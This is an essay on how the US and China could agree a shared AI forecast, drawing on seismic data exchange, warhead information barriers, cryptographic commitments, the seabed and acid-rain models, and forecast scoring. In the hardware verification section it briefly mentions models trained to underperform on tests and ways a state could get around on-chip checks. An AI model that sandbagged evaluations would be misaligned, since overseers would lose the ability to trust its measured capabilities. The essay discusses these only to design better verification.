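Cold War scientists faced a similar choice between summaries and raw data. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool seismic records to detect underground nuclear tests. Its first report, in March 1978, proposed a network of more than fifty observatories and two levels of data. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes Level I as a few numbers that each station would routinely report for every signal, such as its arrival time, dominant frequency and amplitude. Level II was mainly the full waveform, the record of how the ground had moved, which a station would send only if someone asked about a particular event.

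*NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* describes the Soviet Union and its allies as cautious and inclined to move in small steps until 1986. Soviet experts had also stayed away from technical workshops outside Geneva for years. In July 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet ambassador, Victor Israelyan, proposed that international data centres receive and process waveforms.

One can only infer the reasons for the earlier caution. Foreign analysts could have learned far more about Soviet tests, and about the rock under the test sites, from a waveform recorded inside the Soviet Union than from three or four numbers. Cost and technology may also have contributed. In the 1970s stations sent their bulletins by telex at about 80 bits a second, according to Console, and waveforms were many orders of magnitude larger.

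The group ran three large trials:

- In 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries exchanged Level I data for two months, and centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed it.
- In 1991, 60 stations in 34 countries exchanged waveforms as well. Four centres, now including Canberra, used them to refine their lists of events and took turns merging the lists. The experts concluded that one centre would be better.
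- From 1995 to 2000, the main stations sent waveforms continuously to a single centre in Arlington. Its software then went to Vienna to become the first seismic processing system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

The trials don't seem to have changed Moscow's position on waveforms. Israelyan spoke two years after the Level I trial, and the Group of Scientific Experts didn't agree to run a trial with Level II data until 1987. But the experts had kept working through the bad years, so a tested design was available once the politics changed. AI officials who can't yet agree to exchange anything sensitive could likewise design and test an exchange of totals and broad scores.

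Summaries can hide important information, as another episode shows. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. Some Americans suspected that Soviet explosions were well above the limit, judging their size from the strength of one type of seismic wave, the P-wave. In 1988 each country set off a calibration explosion that the other measured on site. The two were similar in size, but one Norwegian station recorded magnitude 6.9 for the Soviet explosion and 5.1 for the American one, a factor of about 60 on that logarithmic scale. Ringdal and colleagues explain that the rock under the American site in Nevada absorbs much more of the energy, and that the ground at the Norwegian station happens to focus signals from the main Soviet site.

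Norwegian scientists had already used digital recordings to study a slower wave, called Lg, which gave a more reliable estimate. That estimate put the Soviet explosion within the limit. An analyst who had kept only P-wave amplitudes could not have made it. A shared AI forecast built on headline scores has the same weakness. If someone later finds that the harness or the marking was wrong, they will need the raw transcripts to work out by how much.

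An AI version of the two levels might have each government report a yearly chip total and one score per test, and answer a small number of requests for more detail, such as the transcripts of one test or a month of power readings from one site. This would be harder to arrange than the seismic version, because instruments in Norway can detect a large explosion in Kazakhstan without Moscow's cooperation, while a training run may leave no trace abroad that a rival could compare with the report.

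### Instruments that answer yes or no

Even a brief measurement of a nuclear warhead's radiation can reveal its design. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began the Trilateral Initiative to find a way for inspectors to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon without learning anything else about the contents.

Their answer was an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation, and a computer locked in the same enclosure compares the reading with agreed thresholds to determine whether plutonium is present, whether it is weapons grade, and whether there is more than a minimum mass. The inspectors see only a green or red light for each question. The initiative ended in 2002 with prototypes but no working inspections.

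Britain and Norway built such an instrument in a joint project that began in 2007. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear-armed state and Britain sent the inspectors, with a piece of radioactive cobalt standing in for the plutonium. Swapping roles made sense because each country had to consider the problem the other side usually faces.

The distrust shifts to the instrument. The host fears a hidden memory that records the spectrum, and the inspector fears a hidden switch that turns the light green. Joint design, very simple electronics and random selection help with both problems. Suppose the host supplies ten identical instruments, and the inspectors pick five to take apart and one of the other five to use. If the host has rigged one instrument, there is a one-in-ten chance that the inspectors use it. Rigging two lowers the host's chance of having a rigged instrument used without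 being caught to about 9%, because the inspectors are more likely to find one. The instrument that has measured the secret must stay behind, so nobody can examine it afterwards.

Choosing instruments at random won't help if they all contain the same bad component and the inspectors can't recognise it. This matters more for AI than for warheads. A plutonium detector can use old, simple parts that both sides understand, but an AI chip has billions of transistors, and very few companies can make one.

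A yes-or-no instrument can also reveal a secret if it is used repeatedly. If a rival may ask whether China has more than seven million chips, then more than 4.5 million, and so on, each answer can halve the range, and ten answers could narrow a range of ten million chips to about 10,000. To prevent this, the two governments would have to fix the thresholds in advance and limit how often anyone could ask.

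### The AI counterparts

Confidential computing is the closest to everyday use. The processor encrypts data while working on it and issues a signed statement of which program is running. This could solve part of the testing problem, because a developer could load its secret model and a rival its secret questions, and only the score would come out. A valid signature shows that the stated program ran on a genuine chip, but Beijing would have to trust an American manufacturer's signature, or Washington a Chinese one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that the versions for AI chips didn't yet support work spread across several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

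Customers usually use trusted execution environments to protect their data from a cloud provider. In a check between rival states, the state being checked owns the building and has months alone with the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to show that someone with physical access could extract secret keys from up-to-date servers with less than $1,000 of equipment, and a government could spend more than that.

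Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. They let someone prove a statement about a secret number without revealing the number. Suppose a state wants to prove its chip total without giving the count at any site. For each site $i$ with $x_i$ chips, it picks a random number $r_i$ and publishes

$$C_i = g^{x_i} h^{r_i}$$

where $g$ and $h$ are agreed public numbers, the arithmetic wraps round at a very large prime, and nobody can express $h$ as a power of $g$. Each $C_i$ hides its count but also fixes it. Multiplying them gives

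$$\prod_i C_i = g^{\sum x_i}\, h^{\sum r_i}$$

The state then publishes only the two sums, and anyone can check that they match the product. It must also prove that no site has a negative count, since a single negative entry could shrink the total. It can do this with a separate zero-knowledge proof.

The proof shows that the state added correctly, but the counts may still be false. Inspectors could choose entries at random, have the state open them, and visit those sites to count the chips. China's industry ministry has declared 52 large sites. If a list had that many and five of the counts were false, ten visits would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one false count. Each sealed entry would also have to include the site's address, or the state could take inspectors to any building with the right number of chips. This method would not detect sites missing from the list.

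Proving that a sum is correct takes little computation, but proving that an AI model was run correctly takes much more. In 2024, zkLLM's developers reported that their system needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Proving an entire frontier training run this way is a long way off.

A trusted cluster is a small group of chips that both sides can physically guard. The developer hands over records of a training run, and the cluster repeats selected parts to check for the same result. A match supports the claim that the declared data and code produced the declared model. Baker and colleagues note that researchers still need tests for code and data designed to pass a partial rerun, and that somebody still has to build the clusters. The developer must also put its most valuable secrets in a building that its rival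 helps to guard.

Petrie and colleagues propose building the trusted party into the hardware. In their design, which they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a second processor inside a tamper-proof case sits between each AI chip and the outside world and monitors everything that goes in and out. Many of these processors can combine their records into one claim, such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP", without revealing the exact figure. If anyone opens the case, the device wipes its keys, and the owners can also set it to destroy the chip.

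For a shared forecast this would be close to ideal, since it could confirm the size of the largest declared run and keep everything else private. It requires an open design that both countries can audit, a supply chain that both can monitor, and a case that can resist tampering by a state with a good laboratory. It would not detect secret methods or chips that lack the device. Petrie and colleagues also admit that nobody has solved how to deal with models trained to underperform on tests, and that checking for such training while protecting privacy is very difficult.

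They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Some optimism is natural, since they are arguing for more research in work commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Baker and colleagues are somewhat less optimistic. In July 2025 they judged that a determined state could probably get around both on-chip and off-chip checks until researchers had made substantial progress. By November 2026 neither the United States nor China had publicly used any of these tools to prove something about AI to the other. Simple disclosures and random visits look more realistic for the next few rounds of their dialogue.

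### Building the tools together

If both sides have to trust an instrument, they probably need to design it together, as Britain and Norway did. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall and colleagues, addresses whether rivals can do this safely. They ask whether joint work on each research topic might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opening to do harm. They find verification mechanisms and shared protocols to be suitable topics.

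That is encouraging, because a shared forecast would depend most on these topics. Researchers can study tamper-proof cases with dummy chips and write a protocol for reporting test results without having any results. By contrast, both teams could learn something they shouldn't know from a joint test of whether a model can design a pathogen.

Some American critics think any cooperation with China on AI carries unacceptable security risks. I find it harder to dismiss the narrower objection that engineers who help design a safeguard also learn how to defeat it.

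Seismologists could publish their methods freely because knowing how a seismometer works does little to help anyone hide an explosion, but knowing how a power sensor recognises a training run could help a developer disguise one. The safest joint designs would still work when a cheat knows exactly how they operate, a standard cryptographers already apply to their own systems.

### A sealed forecast

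A hash function, a cryptographic tool that is ready now and needs no special hardware, turns any text into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find two texts with the same string. A government can therefore publish the hash of a forecast today, which cryptographers call a commitment, and publish the forecast itself later.

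Suppose the two governments agree on 1 December 2026 to forecast the chance that some model will complete half of a named set of month-long tasks before July 2028, and Beijing's analysts put it at 70%. If Beijing published only the hash of "70%", Washington could find the forecast by hashing every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and looking for a match. A laptop can make those 101 attempts in less than a thousandth of a second. A chip forecast would be no safer, because a range of 2 to 12 million chips in steps of 100,000 also has only 101 possible answers.

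Beijing should therefore add a long random string $s$ to its forecast $p$ and publish

$$c = H(p \,\|\, s)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and the two bars mean that one text follows the other. If $s$ has 256 random bits, Washington would have to search about $10^{79}$ combinations. In July 2028 Beijing reveals $p$ and $s$, and Washington recomputes the hash. If it matches $c$, Beijing had settled on 70% by the day it published the seal. Each forecast needs a new random string, because a government that reused one would expose all its other sealed forecasts to guessing as soon as it opened the first.

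A government could still cheat by sealing several forecasts and opening only the best. If it sealed forecasts of 5% and 95% for the same event, it could open the more accurate one and look far-sighted whatever happened. Even an honest government might open its five best forecasts out of twenty and let people forget the rest. To prevent this, the two sides would need a numbered list of questions with one seal for each, and a rule that an unopened forecast receives the worst possible score. They could also deposit the random strings with a third party so that an embarrassed government couldn't withhold them, although that party might leak them.

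Sealing a forecast weakens a government's motive to mislead. A government skews an open forecast to influence what its rival does next, but a sealed forecast can't influence anyone until it is opened. By then, the government can mainly gain a reputation for accuracy. It may still want its rival to read a particular number in 2028, and it can make forecasts about its own chip purchases come true by buying more or fewer chips. Questions about events that neither government controls would give a fairer record.

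A sealed forecast is useless for any decision made before it is opened. It can only make the next forecast more believable. Questions that close within three months would help, because the delegations would have a forecast to open at almost every meeting.

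## Models and bodies that opposing governments have accepted

A shared computer model can inform decisions straight away, unlike a sealed forecast. Opposing governments used such models in two international negotiations, varying the assumptions to see how the results changed. One model estimated the profits of seabed mines, and the other traced sulphur from power stations to distant lakes and forests. Both were easier cases than AI because neither required anyone to reveal military secrets.

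### A mining model for the Law of the Sea

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea began its substantive work in 1974, with delegates from more than 150 countries. By 1977 they had agreed in principle on many subjects, but developing countries would not commit without a deal on mining the deep seabed. Mining companies would collect polymetallic nodules, lumps of ore that contain nickel, copper and cobalt. The UN had declared these the "common heritage of mankind", so the companies would have to pay an international authority for them.

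Developing countries expected mining to be very profitable and wanted high payments, while industrialised countries feared slim profits and wanted low payments. Neither side could prove its view because no such mine existed. Lance Antrim, who helped build the model that got the talks moving, describes what happened in a chapter of Nyhart (1985), *Coastal Zone and Continental Shelf Conflict Resolution*. This is an insiders' account, since the volume's editor, J.D. Nyhart, led the model team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

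The model grew out of an experimental course in law and engineering that MIT ran with Harvard Law School. A graduate student wrote a thesis on how regulation would affect a company's decision to invest in seabed mining. The student had no research budget and worked without a computer, so one calculation took more than a day. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) then paid MIT to expand and computerise the model, because the American government wanted help planning rules for its own mining companies.

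The MIT team split an imaginary project into preparation, mining, shipping and metal processing. They borrowed costs from similar equipment in industries such as offshore oil and shipping, then calculated the project's internal rate of return, $r$, which is the discount rate at which all its yearly cash flows add up to zero:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \frac{R_t - K_t - O_t - X_t - P_t}{(1+r)^t} = 0$$

In year $t$, the project earns revenue $R_t$ and spends $K_t$ on investment, $O_t$ on operating costs, $X_t$ on national taxes and $P_t$ on payments to the seabed authority. A delegate could propose a different system of payments and see how much it lowered the return.

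Industry experts criticised a draft at a workshop in the United States, and MIT published a revised version in March 1978. The Neptune Group, a set of church organisations that helped with the talks, later hosted a full-day session where delegates questioned the team. It held the session away from UN grounds so that the conference would not seem to have already accepted the model. Representatives of European mining companies attacked the model at the session. According to Antrim, their criticism helped convince leaders of the developing countries that an American model would not be biased against them. Norway's ambassador, Jens Evensen, whom developing countries respected, then asked the team to test his own proposal. They had already done so, and he said he would use the results to revise it.

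The model also helped delegates find a deal that suited both sides, because the two sides cared about different things. Developing countries wanted a large total payment and cared little about when it arrived. Companies cared most about income in the early years. A payment of $1 million in year 20 adds $1 million to the total, but at a 15% discount rate it costs a company only about $61,000 in today's money. Moving payments to later years could therefore raise the total with less harm to companies' returns.

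Tommy Koh, the Singaporean ambassador who chaired the group on financial terms, had his experts test many possible compromises on a compact version of the model that ran on an Apple II computer. Former MIT team members who had joined the US delegation operated it, but the delegation had agreed that only Koh's group would see the results. Under the final compromise of 1979, mining companies would pay a royalty of 2% of revenue plus a share of mining profits that rose from 35% to 50% as returns increased. After a company had recovered its investment with interest, the royalty would double and the profit share would range from 40% to 70%.

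MIT tested this compromise on six imaginary mines with different costs and metal prices. Three of them, in 1976 dollars, came out as follows:

| Mine | First-year revenue | Return before payments | Return after payments | Total payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High costs, low revenue | $226.5 million | 9.8% | 8.6% | $429 million |
| Lower costs, slightly higher revenue | $258.2 million | 15.4% | 13.8% | $574 million |
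| Low costs, high revenue, rising prices | $348.5 million | 26.6% | 23.9% | $1,964 million |

Delegates from developing countries could see from the model that a struggling mine would generate little money to share, and that heavy early payments might stop anyone from building it. For a successful mine, American delegates could see that it could pay nearly $2 billion and still earn a return of almost 24%. Antrim quotes a former US negotiator as saying the model showed that some of the developed countries' economic fears were overblown and some of the developing countries' rhetoric was economically unrealistic.

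Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the conference's seabed committee, complained in 1978 that experts were calculating from "fictitious data" while delegates became "mere spectators". He was right that the figures were for a mine nobody had built, and few diplomats could have checked the calculations themselves.

James Sebenius, an economist who had worked on the talks for the US Commerce Department and then advised the MIT team, offered a theory of why the model succeeded. His paper *The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) examined four negotiations and concluded that models can mediate when they appear independent and credible. Opponents can use them as neutral ground for testing proposals, and a government can say that the evidence convinced it, which is easier than conceding to an opponent. He later added that the MIT model's poor fit with the talks had helped. The model included the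 American tax system but little about the treaty's payment terms, so it did not look designed to win the argument.

### The treaty and the mines that never came

The United States refused to sign the treaty that the conference completed in 1982. The Reagan administration had spent a year reviewing the draft and asked for many changes, but none to the financial terms. Antrim considers this perhaps the greatest tribute to the model. Broadus and Hoagland (1984) describe how several countries that hoped to mine the seabed stayed outside the treaty and pursued their own arrangements, which could have grown into a rival "mini-treaty".

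The countries disagreed about who should control the seabed as well as about money, and the argument over control outlived the Cold War. Groves (2012), in *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention*, still objected to placing American companies under an unelected international body. Sebenius had warned that a model may be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash. The argument over control was such a clash, because Washington could not use a better estimate of a mine's profits to decide whether an international authority had any right to a share.

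Later events have also weakened Antrim's tribute. In 1994 governments rewrote the seabed part of the treaty to win over industrialised countries, and they set aside the detailed payment terms that Koh's group had negotiated. The International Seabed Authority later hired a different MIT group, the Materials Systems Laboratory, to work on the same problem. The laboratory's *Development of an Economic Model* (2022) compares new ways of charging miners. Berman, Owley and Broad (2026) report that governments are still negotiating the rules for commercial mining, and argue for a moratorium until scientists understand the environmental effects better.

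The MIT team calculated what a mine would earn if it were built and metal prices followed a certain path, but did not predict when mining would start. No company opened a commercial mine on those terms, so nobody could compare the calculated returns with real ones. Governments can therefore accept a model and use it to reach an agreement without ever learning whether it was accurate.

### Acid rain and the RAINS model

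The sulphur talks used a model for a harder task, helping to decide how much each country would have to cut. Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations drifted across borders and fell as acid rain. Many European governments agreed in 1985 to cut their emissions or cross-border flows by 30%. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* reports that negotiators reached this first agreement without an integrated model. They had little need for one because every country had the same target.

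A tonne of sulphur does more damage in some places than in others. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, developed the Regional Air Pollution Information and Simulation model, or RAINS, to account for this. Scientific organisations from the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries had founded the institute in 1972 so that researchers from East and West could work together. When the Reagan administration withdrew government support in the early 1980s, a private American academy took over the US membership.

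In simplified form, RAINS calculates the sulphur that falls on an area $j$ from each country's emissions $E_i$:

$$D_j = b_j + \sum_i a_{ij}E_i$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the fraction of country $i$'s emissions that lands in area $j$, and $b_j$ is the sulphur landing there from other sources. Scientists estimated a critical load for each area, the amount it could absorb without observable damage. The model then searched for the cheapest set of national cuts that would reduce the sulphur in each area towards that limit.

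Suppose countries A and B each emit a million tonnes of sulphur a year. A tenth of A's sulphur and a fiftieth of B's land on a lake district, so the lakes receive 120,000 tonnes. If each country cuts its emissions by 30%, the lakes receive 36,000 tonnes less. At $500 for each tonne cut, this costs $300 million. Country A could achieve the same result alone by cutting 360,000 tonnes, for $180 million. The second plan saves $120 million overall, but A pays $180 million instead of $150 million, and B pays nothing.

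A therefore has a reason to overstate its costs. Keeping one tonne out of the lakes costs $5,000 if A makes the cut and $25,000 if B does, so A would have to claim five times its real costs before the model assigned the cut to B, and other countries' engineers would notice. In a real calculation with dozens of countries, some would have nearly equal costs, and a small exaggeration could change the result.

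National experts could check the figures for their own country, and they had good reason to. They could run a version of the model on a personal computer, change a figure and see how the cuts changed. Users could also compare policies without first agreeing on Europe's energy future, because they could choose among different paths for energy use, including one that followed official government figures, one with much more natural gas and one without nuclear power.

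The second sulphur protocol, which governments signed in Oslo in 1994, set a different target for each country. Britain, which had stayed out of the 30% agreement, promised to cut emissions to 80% below their 1980 level by 2010. Spain promised 35% by 2000. Several countries accepted smaller or later cuts than those in the model's results.

IIASA's *The RAINS Model* claims that this was the first major environmental agreement to have a computer model at the centre of its negotiations. IIASA has an interest in that claim, and the mining talks show that the general idea was older. IVL, a Swedish environmental research institute, gives more credit to the scientific bodies within Europe's air pollution convention, whose members built trust, IVL believes, by talking to policymakers continuously for years. If IVL is right, a government that copied only the software would miss much of what made the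 model work.

### Why governments accepted the models

Opponents could see what each model assumed, so they could dispute a particular cost or price without rejecting the whole forecast. A summary is a poor substitute for the model itself. When MIT Materials Systems Laboratory (2022) compared four financial models of nodule mining, Germany's economics ministry supplied a report on its model and answered questions, but did not share the model. The researchers could compare its assumptions with the others, but could not change an input and see how the results changed.

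Openness was also easier in these cases than it would be for AI. The MIT team based many of its cost estimates on existing equipment, and RAINS could use published energy statistics. A joint AI model would need figures that companies and governments want to keep secret. One solution would be to publish the equations and give each government its own copy of the model, so that it could enter its chip count privately. Koh's group could similarly test a compromise without showing everyone the result.

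The two cases give less clear evidence on whether a model must come from a neutral place. RAINS did, but the MIT model had American funding and some of its builders sat in the US delegation. Developing countries accepted it because they found no sign that it favoured an American bargaining position. The MIT model was built for an unrelated purpose, which may have helped, as Sebenius thought, but this can't be essential, because governments also used RAINS, which IIASA developed for policy. This is encouraging for AI, where a suitable model would have to be built deliberately.

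A model also gains credibility when its results are unwelcome to the people who paid for it. The MIT model did this by showing that seabed mines could bear higher payments than some industrialised countries had claimed. RAINS is weaker evidence of this, because its institute had members on both sides of the Cold War and almost any result would have disappointed one side. This test is harder to apply to AI forecasts, because a forecast of a short American lead is unwelcome to some officials in Washington and useful to others.

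*A Preliminary Analysis of the Uses of Scientific Models in Dispute Prevention* (Nyhart and Dauer, 1986) distinguishes a ready-made model from one that the parties build together. A ready-made model saves time, but people who didn't help make it may not feel bound by its results. Choosing it also means accepting someone else's view of what matters. Building a model together takes longer and forces each side to state its assumptions.

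*Negotiation as Discovery and Design* (Samarasan, 1990) proposes a compromise in which experts maintain a detailed model and negotiators write a simple one that connects to it. Samarasan thinks that all parties must accept and understand the models, at least roughly, and feel that the process is theirs. Leaving everything to technicians would not remove politics, because technicians have interests too. If each side brings its own model, they argue about the software instead of the issue, which Samarasan, borrowing a phrase, calls "the battle of the printout".

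This evidence comes mostly from successes, and the people who built the models wrote much of it. Antrim admits that chance had a lot to do with the MIT model's selection, since other economic models of seabed mining existed. Publishing a model's assumptions and making it easy to rerun probably help, but nobody can tell from two cases how often governments have ignored models that had both features.

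### What a joint AI model would have to assume

A simple AI model that negotiators could understand would need at least the growth of compute, the improvement in training efficiency, and the speed at which AI takes over AI research. Suppose compute grows $g$-fold a year, efficiency would improve $a$-fold a year at today's pace of research, and automation makes research $s$ times as fast. The time in years until effective compute has grown $M$-fold is then

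$$t = \frac{\ln M}{\ln g + s \ln a}$$

The table below applies this to China, for a thousandfold increase ($M = 1{,}000$) and tenfold efficiency gains each year ($a = 10$). The first row uses the growth in China's official compute figures up to June 2026, and the other two use invented figures.

| Supply of chips | Growth in compute | Research at today's speed | Research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
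| Grows as it did to mid-2026 | 2.8-fold a year | 25 months | 15 months |
| Grows slowly under tighter export rules | 1.5-fold a year | 31 months | 17 months |
| Stops growing | None | 36 months | 18 months |

Doubling the speed of research brings the date forward by ten months in the first row, while stopping all growth in compute would delay it by only 11 months. Two governments that agreed about every chip could still have forecasts almost a year apart because they disagreed about automation, which neither can measure well. The indicators that Chan and colleagues propose, such as how researchers spend their time, would help to estimate $s$.

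The formula leaves out two effects that would matter in practice. Researchers need compute for experiments, so a shortage of chips would probably slow efficiency gains as well. And $s$ would not stay constant if each new model made the next one easier to build. In a useful joint model, the strength of both effects would have to be explicit, and users should be able to switch them off.

Chinese experts might object to the choice of inputs. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Lu Chuanying argues that both main camps in the debate about artificial general intelligence (AI that can learn and reason across many fields) assume that technology and industry drive progress while the state merely supports or regulates it. A model with three technical inputs would share this assumption. Beijing might want a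 fourth input for state investment, and Washington would then have to decide whether adding it reflected a fact about AI or a political claim about Chinese planning.

### Forecasts that depend on policy

Two governments can accept the same model and still give different forecasts because they expect different policies. Suppose they agree that a Chinese developer has a 70% chance of completing a certain training run before 2029 if export rules stay the same, and a 40% chance if Washington tightens them. Washington privately thinks it is 80% likely to tighten them, while Beijing puts the chance at 30%. Their overall forecasts are then

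$$0.8 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 46\%$$

for Washington and

$$0.3 \times 40\% + 0.7 \times 70\% = 61\%$$

for Beijing. It would look as though they disagreed about Chinese AI when they disagreed only about American policy. Worse, Beijing could work backwards from Washington's 46% and learn how likely Washington was to change the rules. Publishing the two conditional forecasts (70% and 40%) would show where the governments agree without revealing anyone's plans.

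Making a forecast conditional also helps protect it from being discredited when governments act on it. If a shared warning about dangerous systems in 2029 persuaded both governments to pause, the systems would not arrive on time and critics could call the warning alarmist. A forecast that began "if neither country pauses" would simply no longer apply. It would need to define a pause, though, since governments could stop the largest training runs and let research on better methods continue, as in the last row of the table.

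Asking people what will happen if Washington tightens its export rules can produce misleading forecasts, because Washington is more likely to tighten them when Chinese progress alarms it, as Bessent's talk of sanctions after the release of Kimi K3 suggests. Tighter rules may therefore coincide with faster Chinese progress, even if the rules slow it down. A forecaster who accounted for this could correctly predict faster Chinese progress if the rules are tightened, and a careless reader would conclude that export controls help China. Users of a model can avoid this confusion by changing the export rule and holding everything else constant, as RAINS users did when they switched energy paths.

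Four yes-or-no conditions require 16 forecasts, one for each combination, and only one combination will occur. The two governments would probably do better to use only the few conditions that matter most, such as the export rules on a stated date and whether either country pauses. They should also specify how strictly the rules are enforced, because a ban that smugglers easily evade would have a different effect from the same ban with strict inspections.

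### Who could vouch for a joint model

A shared model would need an organisation to maintain it, check proposed changes and publish the results. According to IIASA's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*, the institute still does this for Europe's air pollution convention as its official centre for this kind of modelling. AI has no equivalent, but three existing efforts come closest.

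| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | American and Chinese policy experts |
| Role of governments | They nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | The General Assembly appoints the members | None formally |
| United States in 2026 | Declined to back the February edition | Voted against the appointments | Experts take part unofficially |
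| China in 2026 | Backed the February edition | Voted for the appointments | Experts take part unofficially |
| Forecasts | Trend projections and scenarios | Not required; reviews existing research | None; publishes shared definitions |

Of the bodies in this section, the International AI Safety Report has done the most forecasting. Its first full edition, in January 2025, projected that if recent trends continued, some models would be trained by the end of 2026 with about 100 times as much compute as the largest models of 2023. The 2026 edition considered scenarios up to 2030 in which progress slows, continues or speeds up. The report's writers control its text. At least one influential Chinese expert, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's security centre, relies on its findings about cyberattacks and biological risks in her contribution to Xiao and colleagues.

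The report is most vulnerable to objections from Washington. The Trump administration might distrust Bengio, who has campaigned for more caution about AI, while Beijing could object that the British government hosts the secretariat. The report's experts could still review a joint model despite these objections, but each government would want a say in choosing them.

The UN panel has a better claim to represent the whole world, which is what the current US administration dislikes about it. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) recounts that in September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China supports a central role for the UN. If the panel ran the model, accepting its forecast could look like accepting China's view of who should govern AI, almost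 regardless of the forecast's technical quality. Similarly, in the seabed dispute, the United States objected to the institution even though it could accept the numbers.

Unofficial talks avoid this problem because nobody has to endorse them. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held 14 rounds since October 2019, according to Xiao and colleagues. China Focus reports that private foundations pay for the dialogue and that its experts updated their joint glossary of AI terms in January 2026. The disagreement over "super intelligence" shows why a shared forecast would need such a glossary.

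Scientists also meet through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At their Beijing session in March 2024, American and Chinese participants agreed on red lines for AI, including that it should not copy itself without human control. The Singapore Consensus of 2025, a list of research priorities, had 88 signatories from 11 countries. These efforts show that experts can agree on which dangers deserve attention. A rival state would find it more useful to know when those dangers might arrive, and there is no evidence here that the same experts could agree on a date.

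The China Focus essay, a runner-up in a student competition, describes a trade-off between independence and influence. American experts in these talks are fairly independent but have little influence in Washington, where specialists in security competition dominate. Chinese experts often work closer to the state, which gives them influence but makes foreigners wonder whether they are speaking for themselves. Both governments might therefore ignore a forecast by the most independent pair of experts, and each might suspect one by a pair with real influence on the other side.

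An unofficial group would be a sensible place to try a joint model first. The Neptune Group's workshop let delegates question MIT's model without committing their governments to it. A Brookings–Tsinghua session could do the same, so a failed model would not embarrass either government. Officials could bring the model into the government dialogue if both sides found it useful.

### Line-by-line approval

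A shared AI forecast could gain official standing through a process like that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Scientists write the panel's assessment reports, but governments must approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the full report. A government that has accepted every sentence will find it hard to dismiss the summary later as foreign propaganda.

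But one government can also block a sentence because it is inconvenient. At a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, governments removed charts from a summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, partly because the categories could have affected their negotiations over who should cut emissions. Robert Stavins, who helped lead the chapter on international agreements, complained publicly that governments had deleted nearly three-quarters of the draft text on that subject. The deleted material stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read.

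A forecast of American and Chinese AI would be even more vulnerable because, with only two governments involved, either could veto any line. They would probably start by vetoing the comparisons that make a forecast useful, such as each country's compute or the size of the American lead. They might agree only that AI could advance quickly and that the future was uncertain. Approval also takes time. Climate assessments appear years apart, but an AI forecast can be out of date within a few months.

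The governments could instead approve the model's questions, equations and permitted inputs before it ran, and leave the results to independent experts. Each government could publish its objections next to a result but could not delete it. Neither government could then vote on the results, which they would be most tempted to change, but they could still bargain over the inputs. If they already had private copies of the model, each would know in advance which inputs produced a forecast it liked. The experts could limit the effect of this bargaining by running the model across the whole range of inputs that either government had proposed and publishing every result.

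## Scoring forecasts against outcomes

If experts run a joint model on both governments' inputs, they will produce several forecasts, and events will eventually show which were closest. A government that has often been right deserves more trust next time. But a good score is evidence of honesty only if lying would have made the score worse, and a record long enough to show skill can take years to build.

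### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it gives. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote examples of poor calibration from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of pundits' ten-year forecasts. Optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak outcomes that happened 12% of the time.

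Someone who knows very little can still be well calibrated. Foster and Hart (2023) imagine that it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, while another gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score separates them. For $n$ questions, it is the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

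$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who foresees each day's weather scores 0, and one who always gives a 50% chance of rain scores 0.25. Foster and Hart split the score into two parts, $B = K + R$. $K$ is the calibration error, which is zero for both forecasters if it rains on half the days. $R$ measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast.

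A forecaster who cares only about the Brier score should state its true belief. If it believes that an event has probability $q$ but announces $p$, it expects a score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

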